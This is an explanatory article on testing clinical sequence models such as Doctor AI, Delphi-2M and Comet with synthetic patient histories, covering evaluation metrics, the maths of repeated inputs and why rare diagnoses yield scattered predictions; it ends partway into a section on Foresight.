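# Testing clinical sequence models with synthetic patients

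## How synthetic patients are used to examine a clinical sequence model

A clinical sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes a patient's medical records in time order and predicts what comes next, such as the diagnoses at the next visit, the drugs a doctor will order, or whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month. Researchers train these models on electronic health records from hospitals and clinics. In *Doctor AI*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) described an early neural version trained on the records of about 264,000 patients of a Californian medical group. Training sets have since grown much larger. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained their Comet models on the records of 118 million patients.

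The standard way to examine such a model is a held-out test, which compares the trained model's predictions for real patients kept out of training with what happened to them. A researcher can also invent a patient history, called a synthetic patient, feed it to the trained model without changing the model's weights, and look at the predictions. This kind of test is called a probe. In the best-known early probe, Choi and colleagues compared Doctor AI's response to hypertension, which is common, with its response to Klinefelter's syndrome, a chromosomal condition that is rare in the records.

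### What a record looks like to the model

These models receive medical codes as input, which leave out most of what happens in a consultation. Every diagnosis has a code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which exists in successive editions, and drugs and procedures have their own coding systems. Doctor AI represents a patient as a series of visits, each with a date and the set of codes that staff entered on that date. It converts each set into a vector with one position for every code in the data, holding 1 if the code occurred in that visit and 0 if it did not. With a vocabulary of five codes, a visit with the first and third would be (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The real vocabulary had 38,594 codes and the average visit had 3.22 of them, so the vectors are almost entirely zeros. The average patient had about 55 visits.

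The model predicts broader categories than the codes it takes as input. Choi and colleagues grouped the detailed diagnosis codes into 1,183 categories and the drugs into 595 classes, reasoning that a doctor who learns that tuberculosis is likely does not need to know which of its 70 subcodes to expect.

Newer models mostly use a single stream of tokens, and the choice of tokens limits which synthetic patients anyone can build. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) represents a life as pairs of a diagnosis and the age in days at which it first appeared. The training data for its model, Delphi-2M, therefore contained no repeated diagnoses, and a synthetic history that repeats one code would be very unlike that data. Comet keeps repeats, splits each diagnosis into one to three tokens of increasing detail, and marks the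 gaps between events with tokens for lengths of time. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of the usual range of results that contains the value. A mildly high result and a dangerously high one can therefore get the same tokens, and Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can compress rare but clinically meaningful extremes. They also kept only the 1,500 most common procedures, which cover 97.3% of all procedure events, so a synthetic patient for Comet cannot include a procedure outside that list.

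### From a history to an output distribution

Doctor AI is a recurrent neural network, which works through the visits one at a time and carries a running summary of the patient forward. The summary is a vector of 2,000 numbers, the hidden state h. At visit i the network computes a candidate state h̃ᵢ from the new codes and the old state, and then blends the candidate with the old state:

hᵢ = zᵢ ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + (1 − zᵢ) ∘ h̃ᵢ

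Here ∘ means multiplication position by position, and zᵢ is a vector of values between 0 and 1, the update gate, which the network computes from the same two ingredients. Where zᵢ is near 1 the old summary survives and the new visit hardly counts; where it is near 0 the candidate replaces it. (A further gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.) After the last visit, the network turns the hidden state into one score sⱼ for each possible output code and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

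pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Every pⱼ is positive and together they sum to 1. This is the output distribution, and it is what most probes examine.

Delphi-2M and Comet are transformers. For each position in the history, a transformer takes a weighted combination of the earlier tokens, in several layers, so a diagnosis from thirty years back can directly affect the prediction without passing through a running summary. Delphi-2M gives each possible next event j a daily rate λⱼ = exp(sⱼ). The probability that j comes before all the others is λⱼ / Σₖ λₖ, which is the softmax again. If the rate stays constant, the probability that j happens within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25 λⱼ).

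Comet estimates risk by simulation. Given a patient's history, the model generates the next event, appends it, and repeats until it has covered the period in question. Waxler and colleagues run many simulations per patient and take the share in which, for example, a stroke occurs as the probability of a stroke. For first onsets of disease, they ran 60 simulations per patient, so the smallest estimate above zero was 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Every disease in that set of tasks occurred in fewer than 1.5% of the patients. Waxler and colleagues suspect that more simulations per patient would help on these tasks.

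### What held-out tests measure

Choi and colleagues scored Doctor AI by top-k recall, the share of the codes occurring at the next visit that were among the model's k most probable codes. The best version reached 79.58% for diagnoses at k = 30, but listing the codes that had been most frequent in the same patient's earlier visits scored 71.68%. Chronic patients get the same codes repeatedly, so a metric that counts every recurrence as a success rewards a model for copying. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, call this a key pitfall in evaluating such models and recommend separating new onsets from repeats. Top-k metrics are still in use. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, has top-5 code accuracy as its primary measure.

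The usual measure for a single outcome is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Delphi-2M averages about 0.76 across diagnoses when Shmatko and colleagues compare patients of the same sex and similar age. AUROC depends only on the order of the risk estimates, so dividing them all by ten would not change it. Checking calibration would reveal that error. This involves grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who later had the outcome; of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about a fifth should have it. Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, a benchmark of these models on New York hospital records, complain that most earlier benchmarks stopped at AUROC and left out calibration and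 performance in patient subgroups.

None of these numbers is a good measure of how the model handles a condition that few test patients have. Top-k recall pools all codes, so the frequent ones dominate it. If a code makes up one in 10,000 of the codes to be predicted, missing it every time lowers recall by only 0.01 percentage points. Scoring each condition separately avoids the pooling, but a rare condition has too few patients for a precise estimate. If 25 test patients have a condition and the model correctly predicts it for about half of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. With 5,000 such patients, it would be under 1.5 points.

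For this reason, researchers often leave out the conditions with the fewest cases. Delphi-2M covers 1,256 diagnoses, but Shmatko and colleagues had enough validation cases to compute an AUROC for only 906 of them in men and 957 in women, partly because some diagnoses occur in only one sex. When they later tested the model on the years after a cut-off date, they required at least 25 cases. Even when there are enough cases to compute a score, the result can depend on the metric if cases are few. On six first-onset tasks, each with about 5,000 patients and therefore at most about 75 cases, the largest Comet model beat purpose-built models on one task by AUROC but on all six by the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of the flagged patients really have the disease.

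Held-out patients usually come from the same records as the training patients and share their quirks, so adding more test patients would not fix every problem. The UK Biobank, the research cohort behind Delphi-2M, has hospital data for only some participants and periods. In that data, 93% of cases of septicaemia, a blood infection, are recorded through hospital records. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who have any other hospital record as in people who have none. Part of that difference may be real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker, but part appears to be an artefact of which records were available. A model that learns this artefact will be credited for it when tested on held-out patients from the same cohort.

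In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism of how language models are tested: held-out data carry the biases of the training data, and a single average does not show where a model fails. They adopted behavioural testing from software engineering, in which the tester writes inputs to test one ability and checks the outputs without looking inside the system. One commercial sentiment classifier misclassified 76.4% of their simple sentences with a negation, such as "I didn't love the food". Testing with synthetic patients applies this approach to medicine and avoids the shortage of real cases, because a tester can write a rare disease into a made-up history as easily as a common one.

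### Four ways to construct a synthetic patient

The crudest way to construct a synthetic patient is to repeat one code at every visit, as Choi and colleagues did. Because the history contains no other codes, the prediction shows how the model responds to that code and to its repetition. No real patient has such a record, which raises the problem of off-distribution inputs.

Clinicians can write a coherent patient history, with the symptoms, tests and diagnoses that a real case might have, and then judge whether the model's predictions make sense. Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Foresight*. Five clinicians assessed the model's predictions for 34 constructed timelines, according to *CEHR-XGPT* (2025). Such a small number is typical of the method. Ribeiro and colleagues note that test cases written from scratch can be of high quality and can target things that are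 rare in the data, but that they take effort to write and tend to cover a narrow range of situations.

Altering real records takes less work per case, because one rule can produce a synthetic patient from every record. Shmatko and colleagues did this to find out which past events drive Delphi-2M's predictions. They replaced one or more diagnoses in a real history with a "no event" token, or swapped the sex token, and recorded how the output changed. An alteration can also serve as a pass-or-fail test if the tester states beforehand how the prediction should respond. Software engineers call this expected relationship a metamorphic relation. Under some relations, the prediction should stay the same. For instance, Comet's training data list same-day diagnoses in random order, so shuffling them in a test record should leave the predictions roughly unchanged. Under other relations, the prediction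 should change in a known direction.

The same design works on medical chatbots, whose input is prose. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) pairs each standard case with a stressed version, with 40 pairs for each of six kinds of stress. One kind replaces medical terms with the patient's own words, such as "I've been throwing up blood", and the model should treat the case as no less urgent.

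In the remaining method, an algorithm constructs the synthetic patient. The tester picks an output, such as the predicted risk of death, and the algorithm searches for an input that raises or lowers it. For a neural network, the algorithm can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Repeatedly changing the input in that direction is called gradient ascent. Pias, Afrose and colleagues used it in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025) to test models that predict death in intensive care. An earlier paper, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models* (2018), uses the predictive model's output to generate altered records and find where in a record the prediction is most sensitive to changes. A search can find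 failures that nobody thought to look for. But it has no built-in medical constraints, so unless the tester adds them, it may return combinations of values that no human body could produce.

In this literature, "synthetic patient" more often means an artificial record generated in bulk for use as data. *EHRWorld* (2026) mentions Synthea, a rule-based simulator, among the tools that produce records for data augmentation and benchmarking, and *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* uses 23,072 Synthea patients as one of its datasets. Shmatko and colleagues trained a copy of Delphi-2M only on histories that the original had generated. On real validation patients, the copy reached an average AUROC of 0.74, three points below the original, which suggests that such data could stand in for private records. Bulk records must resemble real ones statistically to be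 useful for training, but a synthetic patient used as a probe need not, because its author chooses the input for what it will reveal, and a single one may be enough. The futures that Comet simulates differ from both, since they are the model's outputs.

### Measuring how spread out a prediction is

A synthetic patient has no true next visit, so there is nothing to compute recall against. One thing a tester can always measure is the shape of the output distribution: whether the model bets on a few codes or spreads its probability over many. The standard measure is entropy. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

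H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits, where options with probability zero contribute nothing. Perplexity puts the same quantity on a more readable scale:

PP(p) = 2^H(p)

A model might give four possible next diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1, −2, −3 and −3, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, which means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely diagnoses. Four equally likely diagnoses would give an entropy of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. With Doctor AI's 1,183 diagnosis categories, perplexity can range from 1, when the model puts all the probability on one category, to 1,183, when it gives every category the same probability.

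In work on language models, perplexity usually refers instead to how much probability a model gave to the text that actually followed, averaged over a test set. Choi and colleagues plot the perplexity of Doctor AI's response to their synthetic patients but don't print a formula. That usual measure needs a true continuation, which these patients don't have, so the plot presumably shows the perplexity of the output distribution as defined here.

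Perplexity can overstate a model's uncertainty when a visit has several codes at once. If a model predicted three codes with no uncertainty and divided its softmax probability evenly among them, its perplexity would still be 3. Perplexities from different models also aren't directly comparable, because Delphi-2M spreads its probability over whole diagnoses, while Comet spreads it over tokens that may each be a third of a diagnosis.

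Perplexity is also blind to which codes get the probability. Suppose the four probabilities above are simply the base rates, the frequencies of the four diagnoses in the whole population. A model that returns them unchanged has ignored the patient's history. Now suppose the model returns them in reverse order, 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The perplexity is still 3.4, but the history has plainly made a difference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence tells the two cases apart. It measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q:

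D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With the base rates as q, the divergence is 0 for the unchanged prediction and 0.875 bits for the reversed one. The divergence is never negative, generally changes if p and q are swapped, and is infinite if p gives some probability to an option that has zero probability under q. The base rates are a natural reference for a probe because a model should predict them when the history is uninformative. In an altered-record probe, the prediction for the unaltered record can be the reference instead.

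### Three meanings of "plausible"

Reports on clinical sequence models often conclude that the predictions are plausible or clinically meaningful. This can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A prediction can be plausible in the sense that it matches the training data, which is how Waxler and colleagues use the word in their section on "plausibility statistics". They had Comet generate 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and checked that diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures appeared about as often, and in about the same pairs, as in those patients' real following year. A model can pass this check by reproducing whatever the records contain, including the gaps in hospital data that raised Delphi-2M's septicaemia predictions.

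"Plausible" can also mean consistent with medical knowledge. Choi and colleagues use the word this way for a patient for whom Doctor AI wrongly predicted cataracts and disorders of refraction. They count the predictions as plausible because the patient had a history of visual disturbances. A clinician reading an invented history has to make the same sort of judgement, because there is no actual outcome to check. This standard is easy to meet, since common conditions such as hypertension or raised cholesterol will seem reasonable for nearly any older adult.

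Whether a prediction is safe to act on is a much harder question, and it depends on what happens when the model is wrong. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an incorrect prediction can matter more than a correct one, because it can harm the patient. Safety also depends on what the action would change. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading Delphi-2M's associations as causes that a doctor could use to alter the course of a disease. Waxler and colleagues say Comet cannot yet be used to answer questions such as what would happen if a patient started metformin today. They also leave prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the time of the prediction, to future work.

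## Why a rare diagnosis can produce a scattered prediction

Choi and colleagues fed Doctor AI 200 visits coded only for hypertension, and its predictions narrowed to a fairly specific set of diagnoses. When they fed it 200 visits coded only for Klinefelter's syndrome, its predictions were more scattered and made up mostly of common codes. The difference may well arise because the training records contained too few patients with Klinefelter's syndrome, but a comparison of two codes can't establish that. Some of what the experiment measured also comes from repeating the same code.

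### What a repeated input does to a recurrent network

If F stands for the whole computation that turns Doctor AI's previous hidden state and the current visit into the new hidden state, then

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

In an ordinary record x changes from visit to visit. In a history that repeats one code it stays the same, so the network keeps applying one fixed function to its own last result: h(1) = F(h(0), x), h(2) = F(h(1), x), and so on. (The input also includes the number of days since the previous visit, so x is constant only if the tester spaces the visits evenly. Choi and colleagues do not say what spacing they used.)

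A process like this can settle at a fixed point, a state h* that the function maps to itself:

h* = F(h*, x)

For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the update gate is always 0.8 and the candidate state is always 0.5. After one visit the state is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. After two visits it is 0.18, after three 0.244, and after twenty 0.494, approaching 0.5 but never passing it.

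In the real network, the gate and the candidate both depend on the state, but the update equation still constrains where a fixed point can be. Substituting h* for both the old and the new state gives (1 − z) ∘ (h* − h̃) = 0. Since the gate z is always below 1, h* must equal the candidate h̃. The update gate therefore affects whether and how fast the network approaches a fixed point, but not where the fixed point lies.

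At least one such point always exists. The numbers in a standard gated network's state stay between −1 and 1, F is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function that maps such a region into itself. It does not guarantee that the network will move towards it. A sufficient condition for that is that F brings any two states closer together by at least some constant factor c below 1:

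‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ c ‖h − h′‖

F then has exactly one fixed point, and after t visits the remaining distance to it is at most cᵗ times the original distance. After 200 visits, less than a billionth of the distance remains if c = 0.9, but as much as 13% may remain if c = 0.99. If F does not satisfy the condition, it may have several fixed points, in which case the one the network reaches depends on the starting state, or the state may cycle forever.

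Choi and colleagues list the codes that Doctor AI predicted for the two histories "after convergence". If perplexity stops changing from one visit to the next, that is consistent with convergence but doesn't prove it, because probability could still be moving between codes without changing the overall spread. A tester with access to the network can check directly by measuring the distance between successive hidden states. The tester can also start the repetition after several different real histories. If they all lead to the same state, the final prediction depends only on the repeated code, the spacing and the trained weights.

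In that case the state no longer contains any information about how the history began, and the prediction describes the fixed point. No real patient is in that position. The first few predictions are more clinically interesting, because a man could well have one or two recorded visits with a Klinefelter's code and nothing else.

### Repetition in a transformer

A transformer takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors rather than updating a running state that could settle. If the history consists of identical tokens and the model adds no information about position or time, these vectors are all identical, so their average equals that same vector whatever the weights. The same holds in every later layer, so one copy of the code and 200 copies give exactly the same prediction.

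This remains true with rotary position encoding, a common method that changes the attention weights but not the vectors being averaged. Pang and colleagues benchmarked six models, including a Llama-type transformer with rotary encoding and no encoding of time. A history of one repeated token would give the same prediction from the first visit onwards, which would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about the code.

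Real inputs usually contain other tokens, such as those for sex or type of visit, and adding copies of one code reduces their share of the attention. If the history has four other tokens and every token receives equal attention, n copies of the code receive a share of n / (n + 4), which is 20% for one copy and 98% for 200. The prediction drifts towards a limit, but more slowly than in a contracting recurrent network. In models that also encode time, the copies differ from each other. CEHR-BERT, another model in the benchmark, combines each code's vector with embeddings of time and the patient's age, so its predictions can keep changing as the synthetic patient gets older, without reaching a fixed point.

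The analysis of recurrent networks is also relevant to Mamba, a newer design that Pang and colleagues tested. They say it can be interpreted as a generalised gated recurrent network. Mamba also carries a state forward, so repetition can drive that state to a limit.

### Why predictions for a rare code fall back towards base rates

Doctor AI stores a vector for every input code and represents a visit by the sum of the vectors for its codes. During training, a visit can change a code's vector only if the code occurs in that visit. The peculiarities of individual patients mostly average out for a code that occurs in 100,000 visits, but if a code occurs in only 20, whatever else those few patients happened to have will shape its vector. Choi and colleagues ran through the training data 20 times, but that only repeats the same evidence. The version of Doctor AI in the experiment started from vectors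 produced by the Skip-gram algorithm, which gives similar vectors to codes that occur near each other in the records. These are a better start than random numbers, but Skip-gram has the same few occurrences of a rare code to work with.

If the vector carries little reliable information, the hidden state carries little as well, and the prediction has to come from somewhere else. Doctor AI's score for output code j is

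sⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

where h is the hidden state, wⱼ a vector of weights and bⱼ a constant. Training penalises large weights in wⱼ but puts no penalty on bⱼ. Where the data give no good reason to respond to the history, the weights therefore shrink and the constant dominates. A model that used only the constants would give every patient the same prediction, and it would fit the training data best by matching the overall frequencies of the codes.

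*ADAPCLA* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty in models that compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each code. It argues that the many visits without a rare code push its score down and overwhelm the few visits with it. For the usual loss function, the size of each push is the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the code occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a code occurs in one visit out of 10,000 and the model always gives it a probability of 0.0001. Each of the 9,999 visits without the code then pushes the score down by 0.0001, for a total of 0.9999, and the one visit with the code pushes it up by 0.9999, so the pushes cancel. The downward pushes therefore bring the average prediction to the base rate, which is not in itself a distortion. To do better, the model has to find something in the history that distinguishes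 the visits with the code from the rest, and one example in 10,000 provides very little evidence of what that is.

A simple smoothed estimate behaves similarly. Suppose 30% of the patients with a certain diagnosis go on to develop some complication, against a base rate of 2% in the whole population. A cautious statistician might mix what she observes in n patients with the base rate, giving the base rate the weight of 200 patients:

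estimate = (n × observed risk + 200 × 2%) / (n + 200)

If 30% of 50,000 patients have the complication, the estimate is 29.9%. If six of 20 patients have it, the estimate is (6 + 4) / 220, or 4.5%. The diagnosis raises the risk fifteenfold in both cases, but the second estimate includes almost none of that effect.

Smoothing also has the benefit of making the estimate more stable. Among 20 patients with a true risk of 30%, either four or eight complications would be unremarkable. The raw risk would then be 20% or 40%, while the smoothed estimate would be 3.6% or 5.5%, which varies less but is far too low in both cases.

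This formula is only an analogy, and Doctor AI contains neither the formula nor any part that counts as 200 patients. In the model, the penalty on large weights, the starting values and the sharing of weights between codes all have a somewhat similar effect. Nobody chose the strength of that effect directly, and it can differ from code to code.

Falling back to base rates also can't explain everything that Doctor AI predicted after the 200 Klinefelter's visits. Alongside routine examinations and lipid disorders, the predicted diagnoses include cancers of the tongue and the oropharynx, which are almost certainly not among the most frequent diagnoses in a primary care population. They look more like noise from a badly trained vector, or traces of a few individual patients.

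### Four explanations for a scattered output

A scattered prediction has at least four possible causes: the model had too little training data on the disease, the disease takes varied courses, the patient's history is unlike those in the training data, and the coding is too coarse. Hypertension and Klinefelter's syndrome could differ in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

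If patients with a disease go on to have many different problems, a good model should give a scattered prediction. As a control, the tester can compare the spread of the model's output with the spread of diagnoses that real patients with the code had next. Choi and colleagues did not report this comparison for Klinefelter's syndrome. The comparison needs care with rare codes because small samples tend to look less varied than the population they come from. Twenty observed diagnoses can't have a perplexity above 20, even if the true figure is 200. To compare a rare code with a common one fairly, the tester should sample only as many patients with the common code as there are with the rare one.

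A tester could examine the effect of scarce data by probing several hundred codes across the frequency range and plotting perplexity against the number of training patients. The tester has to choose the codes deliberately. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), a study of systems that assign codes to clinical notes, drew 50 notes from each of three frequency bands because uniform sampling produces test sets dominated by common codes. A trend across codes could still reflect other differences between rare and common diseases. A stronger test would replace the input code for hypertension with a new one in 20 random patients who have it, leave the prediction targets unchanged, and retrain the model. This changes the number of patients with the code but not the disease. If the new code gives scattered predictions, scarcity is enough to cause them.

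Several training runs with different random starting values are useful here as well. If M runs give the predictions p₁ to p_M for the same synthetic patient, with average p̄, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ‖p̄)

The first sum measures how uncertain the individual runs are, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose one run gives two diagnoses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Of that, 0.47 bits come from uncertainty within the runs and 0.53 from disagreement between them, so the data do not determine which diagnosis is likely. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the runs may all be predicting the same base rates. The tester should therefore also compute each prediction's divergence from the base rates, which would be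 close to zero in that case.

The off-distribution explanation attributes the scatter to how little the synthetic history resembles the training data. Two hundred visits is nearly four times the average per patient in that data. At the average gap of 76 days, they would span more than 41 years, while the records covered eight. Hypertension is common and chronic and often recurs at visit after visit, so repeating it 200 times probably departs less from the training data than repeating Klinefelter's syndrome. One control is to repeat a made-up code 200 times, giving it a vector of random numbers scaled to the size of the trained vectors. If the output looks like the output for Klinefelter's syndrome, the experiment has measured the network's default response to meaningless repetition. Another control is to put the real code into one visit of an otherwise ordinary record and see whether the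 scatter disappears.

Coarse coding can scatter a prediction because one code may cover patients with very different prospects. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the three-digit code 427, which groups benign sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, with life-threatening ventricular fibrillation. A model that receives only "427" should make a broad prediction however many patients it has trained on. Training one model on the full codes and another on the shortened ones would show how much of the scatter comes from coarse coding. Only coarse input codes can have this effect, because merging output categories removes any uncertainty between them and so can never raise the entropy. Doctor AI merged only its output codes, so coarse coding is a weak explanation for the Klinefelter's result, unless the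 full code itself covers several quite different groups of patients.

The same measurements should come out differently depending on the cause:

| Cause of the scatter | Separate training runs | Divergence from base rates | What real carriers had next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied courses | Agree | Clear, if the disease matters | As scattered as the prediction |
| Too few data | Disagree, or agree on the base rates | Near zero, or different in each run | Often more concentrated |
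| Off-distribution history | May agree or disagree | Could be anything | More concentrated, as are predictions from carriers' real records |
| Coarse coding | Agree | Clear, if the code matters | Scattered overall, concentrated within subgroups |

More than one cause can apply at once. For example, a poorly trained vector also makes any history that contains it somewhat off-distribution. The results for a given code may therefore not match any single row.

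### Evidence on how code frequency affects predictions

Most of the published evidence concerns predicting rare codes, while the Klinefelter's probe used a rare code as input. A code that is rare as an input is usually also rare as an outcome, but a model could handle one badly and the other well.

The Doctor AI group soon reported trouble with rare outcomes themselves. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, wrote that their recurrent network had been ineffective at predicting the onset of cerebral degenerations and developmental disorders, partly because these were so rare in the training data. GRAM was their remedy, and it uses the fact that diagnosis codes form a hierarchy. It replaces the vector for code i with a weighted average of the code's own vector and those of its ancestors in the hierarchy:

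gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The small network that computes them is trained together with the rest of the model, so a code with little data can take most of its vector from broader categories whose vectors have had more training. For Klinefelter's syndrome, those categories would be chromosomal anomalies and, above them, congenital anomalies.

Choi and colleagues found that GRAM was up to 10% more accurate than the plain recurrent network on diseases that were rare in the training data. They also randomly removed training data for heart failure, to vary the amount of data while keeping the disease the same, and report a 3% better AUROC with about a tenth of the data. GRAM changes only the network's input vectors and uses an ordinary softmax output layer, so the gain on rare diseases must have come through the inputs. This suggests that poorly trained input vectors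 had been part of the problem. But the network still falls back on more general patterns, now from related diseases instead of the whole population. Its predictions for a patient with Klinefelter's syndrome might partly be predictions for Down's syndrome, which belongs to the same category.

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses a similar average over ancestors and is trained to predict directly whether a given code will occur in a given period. Its results show that rare outcomes need not be the hardest to predict. On all three datasets, the model ranked patients better for rarer outcomes, with rank correlations between AUROC and frequency of −0.38 to −0.59. A comparison model that simulates patients' futures did worse on rarer outcomes in the largest dataset (+0.45) and showed no clear relationship in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of hospital records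 (+0.11).

The simulating model is at a disadvantage on rare events regardless of what it learned, because it generated only 20 futures per patient. An event with a true probability of 1% will be missing from all 20 about 82% of the time. A probe that reads the output distribution directly avoids this noise. A high AUROC on rare outcomes does not mean that rarity makes prediction easier. In one group of five tasks, the rarest outcome was death within a year, which often has clear warning signs in the record, and the most common was an outpatient visit, which almost anyone might have. Chandak and colleagues also tried randomly chosen tasks, and their model's advantage over the simulating one again grew as outcomes became rarer.

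Results for patients who already have a rare condition are closer to the Klinefelter's case. *EHR2Path* (2025) splits patients into two halves by how rare their diagnoses are and finds little sign that predictions are worse for the rarer half. Accuracy in predicting emergency admissions was 0.72 for patients with rarer conditions and 0.65 for the others. For imminent discharge from intensive care, it was 0.69 in both groups. This is evidence against a general failure on unusual patients, but the split counts half of all patients as rare, and their records contain plenty of other information. A model can predict a discharge from vital signs and drugs without having learned anything about the rare diagnosis, but it can't do this when the history contains only the rare code.

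The steepest frequency effects appear in a related task, in which a model reads a clinical note and assigns its codes. This task involves no forecasting, so varied disease courses can't explain a poor score. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) breaks down results on MIMIC-IV by how often each code occurred in training. Scores are F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of true codes found, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows results for a version that replaces the raw codes with identifiers based on meaning.

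| Occurrences in training | Number of codes | F1, raw codes | F1, semantic identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.75 | 63.24 |
| 101–500 | 887 | 37.66 | 41.73 |
| 51–100 | 760 | 25.33 | 29.12 |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 16.01 | 19.03 |
| 1–10 | 11,279 | 3.53 | 4.15 |

About 70% of the codes are in the bottom row. The semantic identifiers helped most in the middle of the range and very little at the bottom, so better representations did not make up for having ten examples or fewer. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), which groups codes by their first letter, many of the errors on rare letters are predictions of frequent ones. A model that falls back towards base rates would make the same kind of mistake.

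Rare and common codes differ in more than frequency. *RuCCoD* (2025), which tests diagnosis prediction on Russian records, compares a model trained on the codes that doctors had entered with one trained on codes that an automatic system had assigned to the same material. The median F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) rose from 0.1 to 0.6 for the rarest tenth of codes and from 0.4 to 0.7 for the most frequent tenth. Bad labels evidently caused part of the apparent penalty for rarity, but relabelling also changed how many training examples each code had, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) attributes the remaining errors on rare categories more to ambiguous documentation than to scarce data, citing the wide variation in those categories' scores. That inference is shaky, because if a category is also rare in the test set,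 its score will vary widely by chance alone.

The same problem can be seen in record generators, which are sequence models that produce whole artificial histories. A code they have not learned properly may never appear. Jiang and colleagues trained five generators on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC-IV. The records contained 6,955 different diagnosis codes. In roughly 10,000 artificial patients per generator, the best generator, HALO, produced 55.3% of those codes and the worst, CorGAN, produced 21.1%. Across all codes, HALO's frequencies matched the real ones well, with an R² of 0.95. But when Jiang and colleagues divided the codes into ten groups, from most to least common, the agreement of every generator fell steeply from the fifth group onwards and approached zero for the rarest codes.

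These figures make the generator look worse than it is. The real codes came from 45,517 patients, and a code that only one of them had would appear in a random sample of 10,000 real patients 22% of the time, so even a perfect generator would miss many codes. If the codes in the rarest group each belong to one or two patients, their frequencies are nearly identical and there is little variation for a generator to match.

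The rule a generator uses to pick codes from its probabilities can also make rare codes less likely to appear. The GPT-2 baseline chose only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step. CorGAN included a code only if its value reached 0.5. In PromptEHR, Jiang and colleagues added twice the logarithm of each code's training frequency to its score. If one code is 100 times as common as another, this multiplies its odds relative to the rarer code by 10,000. HALO draws each code at random according to its predicted probability, without a cut-off, and it had the best coverage. The other models may therefore have given some of the missing codes reasonable probabilities that the selection rule discarded. A probe can read those probabilities directly, so low coverage in a generator does not imply that a probe would find the same deficit.

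Cui and colleagues' results suggest that the training method matters as well as the amount of data. They measure how often the codes that a generator puts in the same visit also occur together in the training records. On MIMIC-III, HALO scored 0.83 for all pairs but 0.05 on the rare-code version of this measure. Cui and colleagues' own method raises the scores of rare codes early in training, so that the few visits containing them have more influence, and then gradually removes the increase. With the same training patients, this method reached 0.11 for rare codes. When they kept the increase constant throughout training and removed it only at the end, the model produced no usable rare pairs. Scarcity therefore does not fully explain HALO's low rare-code result, but even the improved method did far worse on rare codes than on all pairs, where it reached 0.80.

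## Invented patient histories judged by clinicians

A history written by a clinician can look much more like a real record than 200 repetitions of one code, but clinicians have to score the predictions by judgement alone. The best-known test of this kind used Foresight, a model that Kraljevic and colleagues described in a 2022 preprint and in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. Clinicians considered the model's top forecast relevant for 33 of 34 invented patients. On real patients, its top forecast of a new disorder came true within 30 days only 30% of the time.

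### How the Foresight test worked

Foresight is a transformer whose tokens are medical concepts from SNOMED, a standard clinical vocabulary. A separate program extracts the concepts from doctors' free-text notes, and the pipeline puts them in time order. Kraljevic and colleagues trained three versions, one each on records from King's College Hospital in London, a South London mental health trust and the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-III. The clinicians tested the King's version, which was trained on records from about 710,000 patients.

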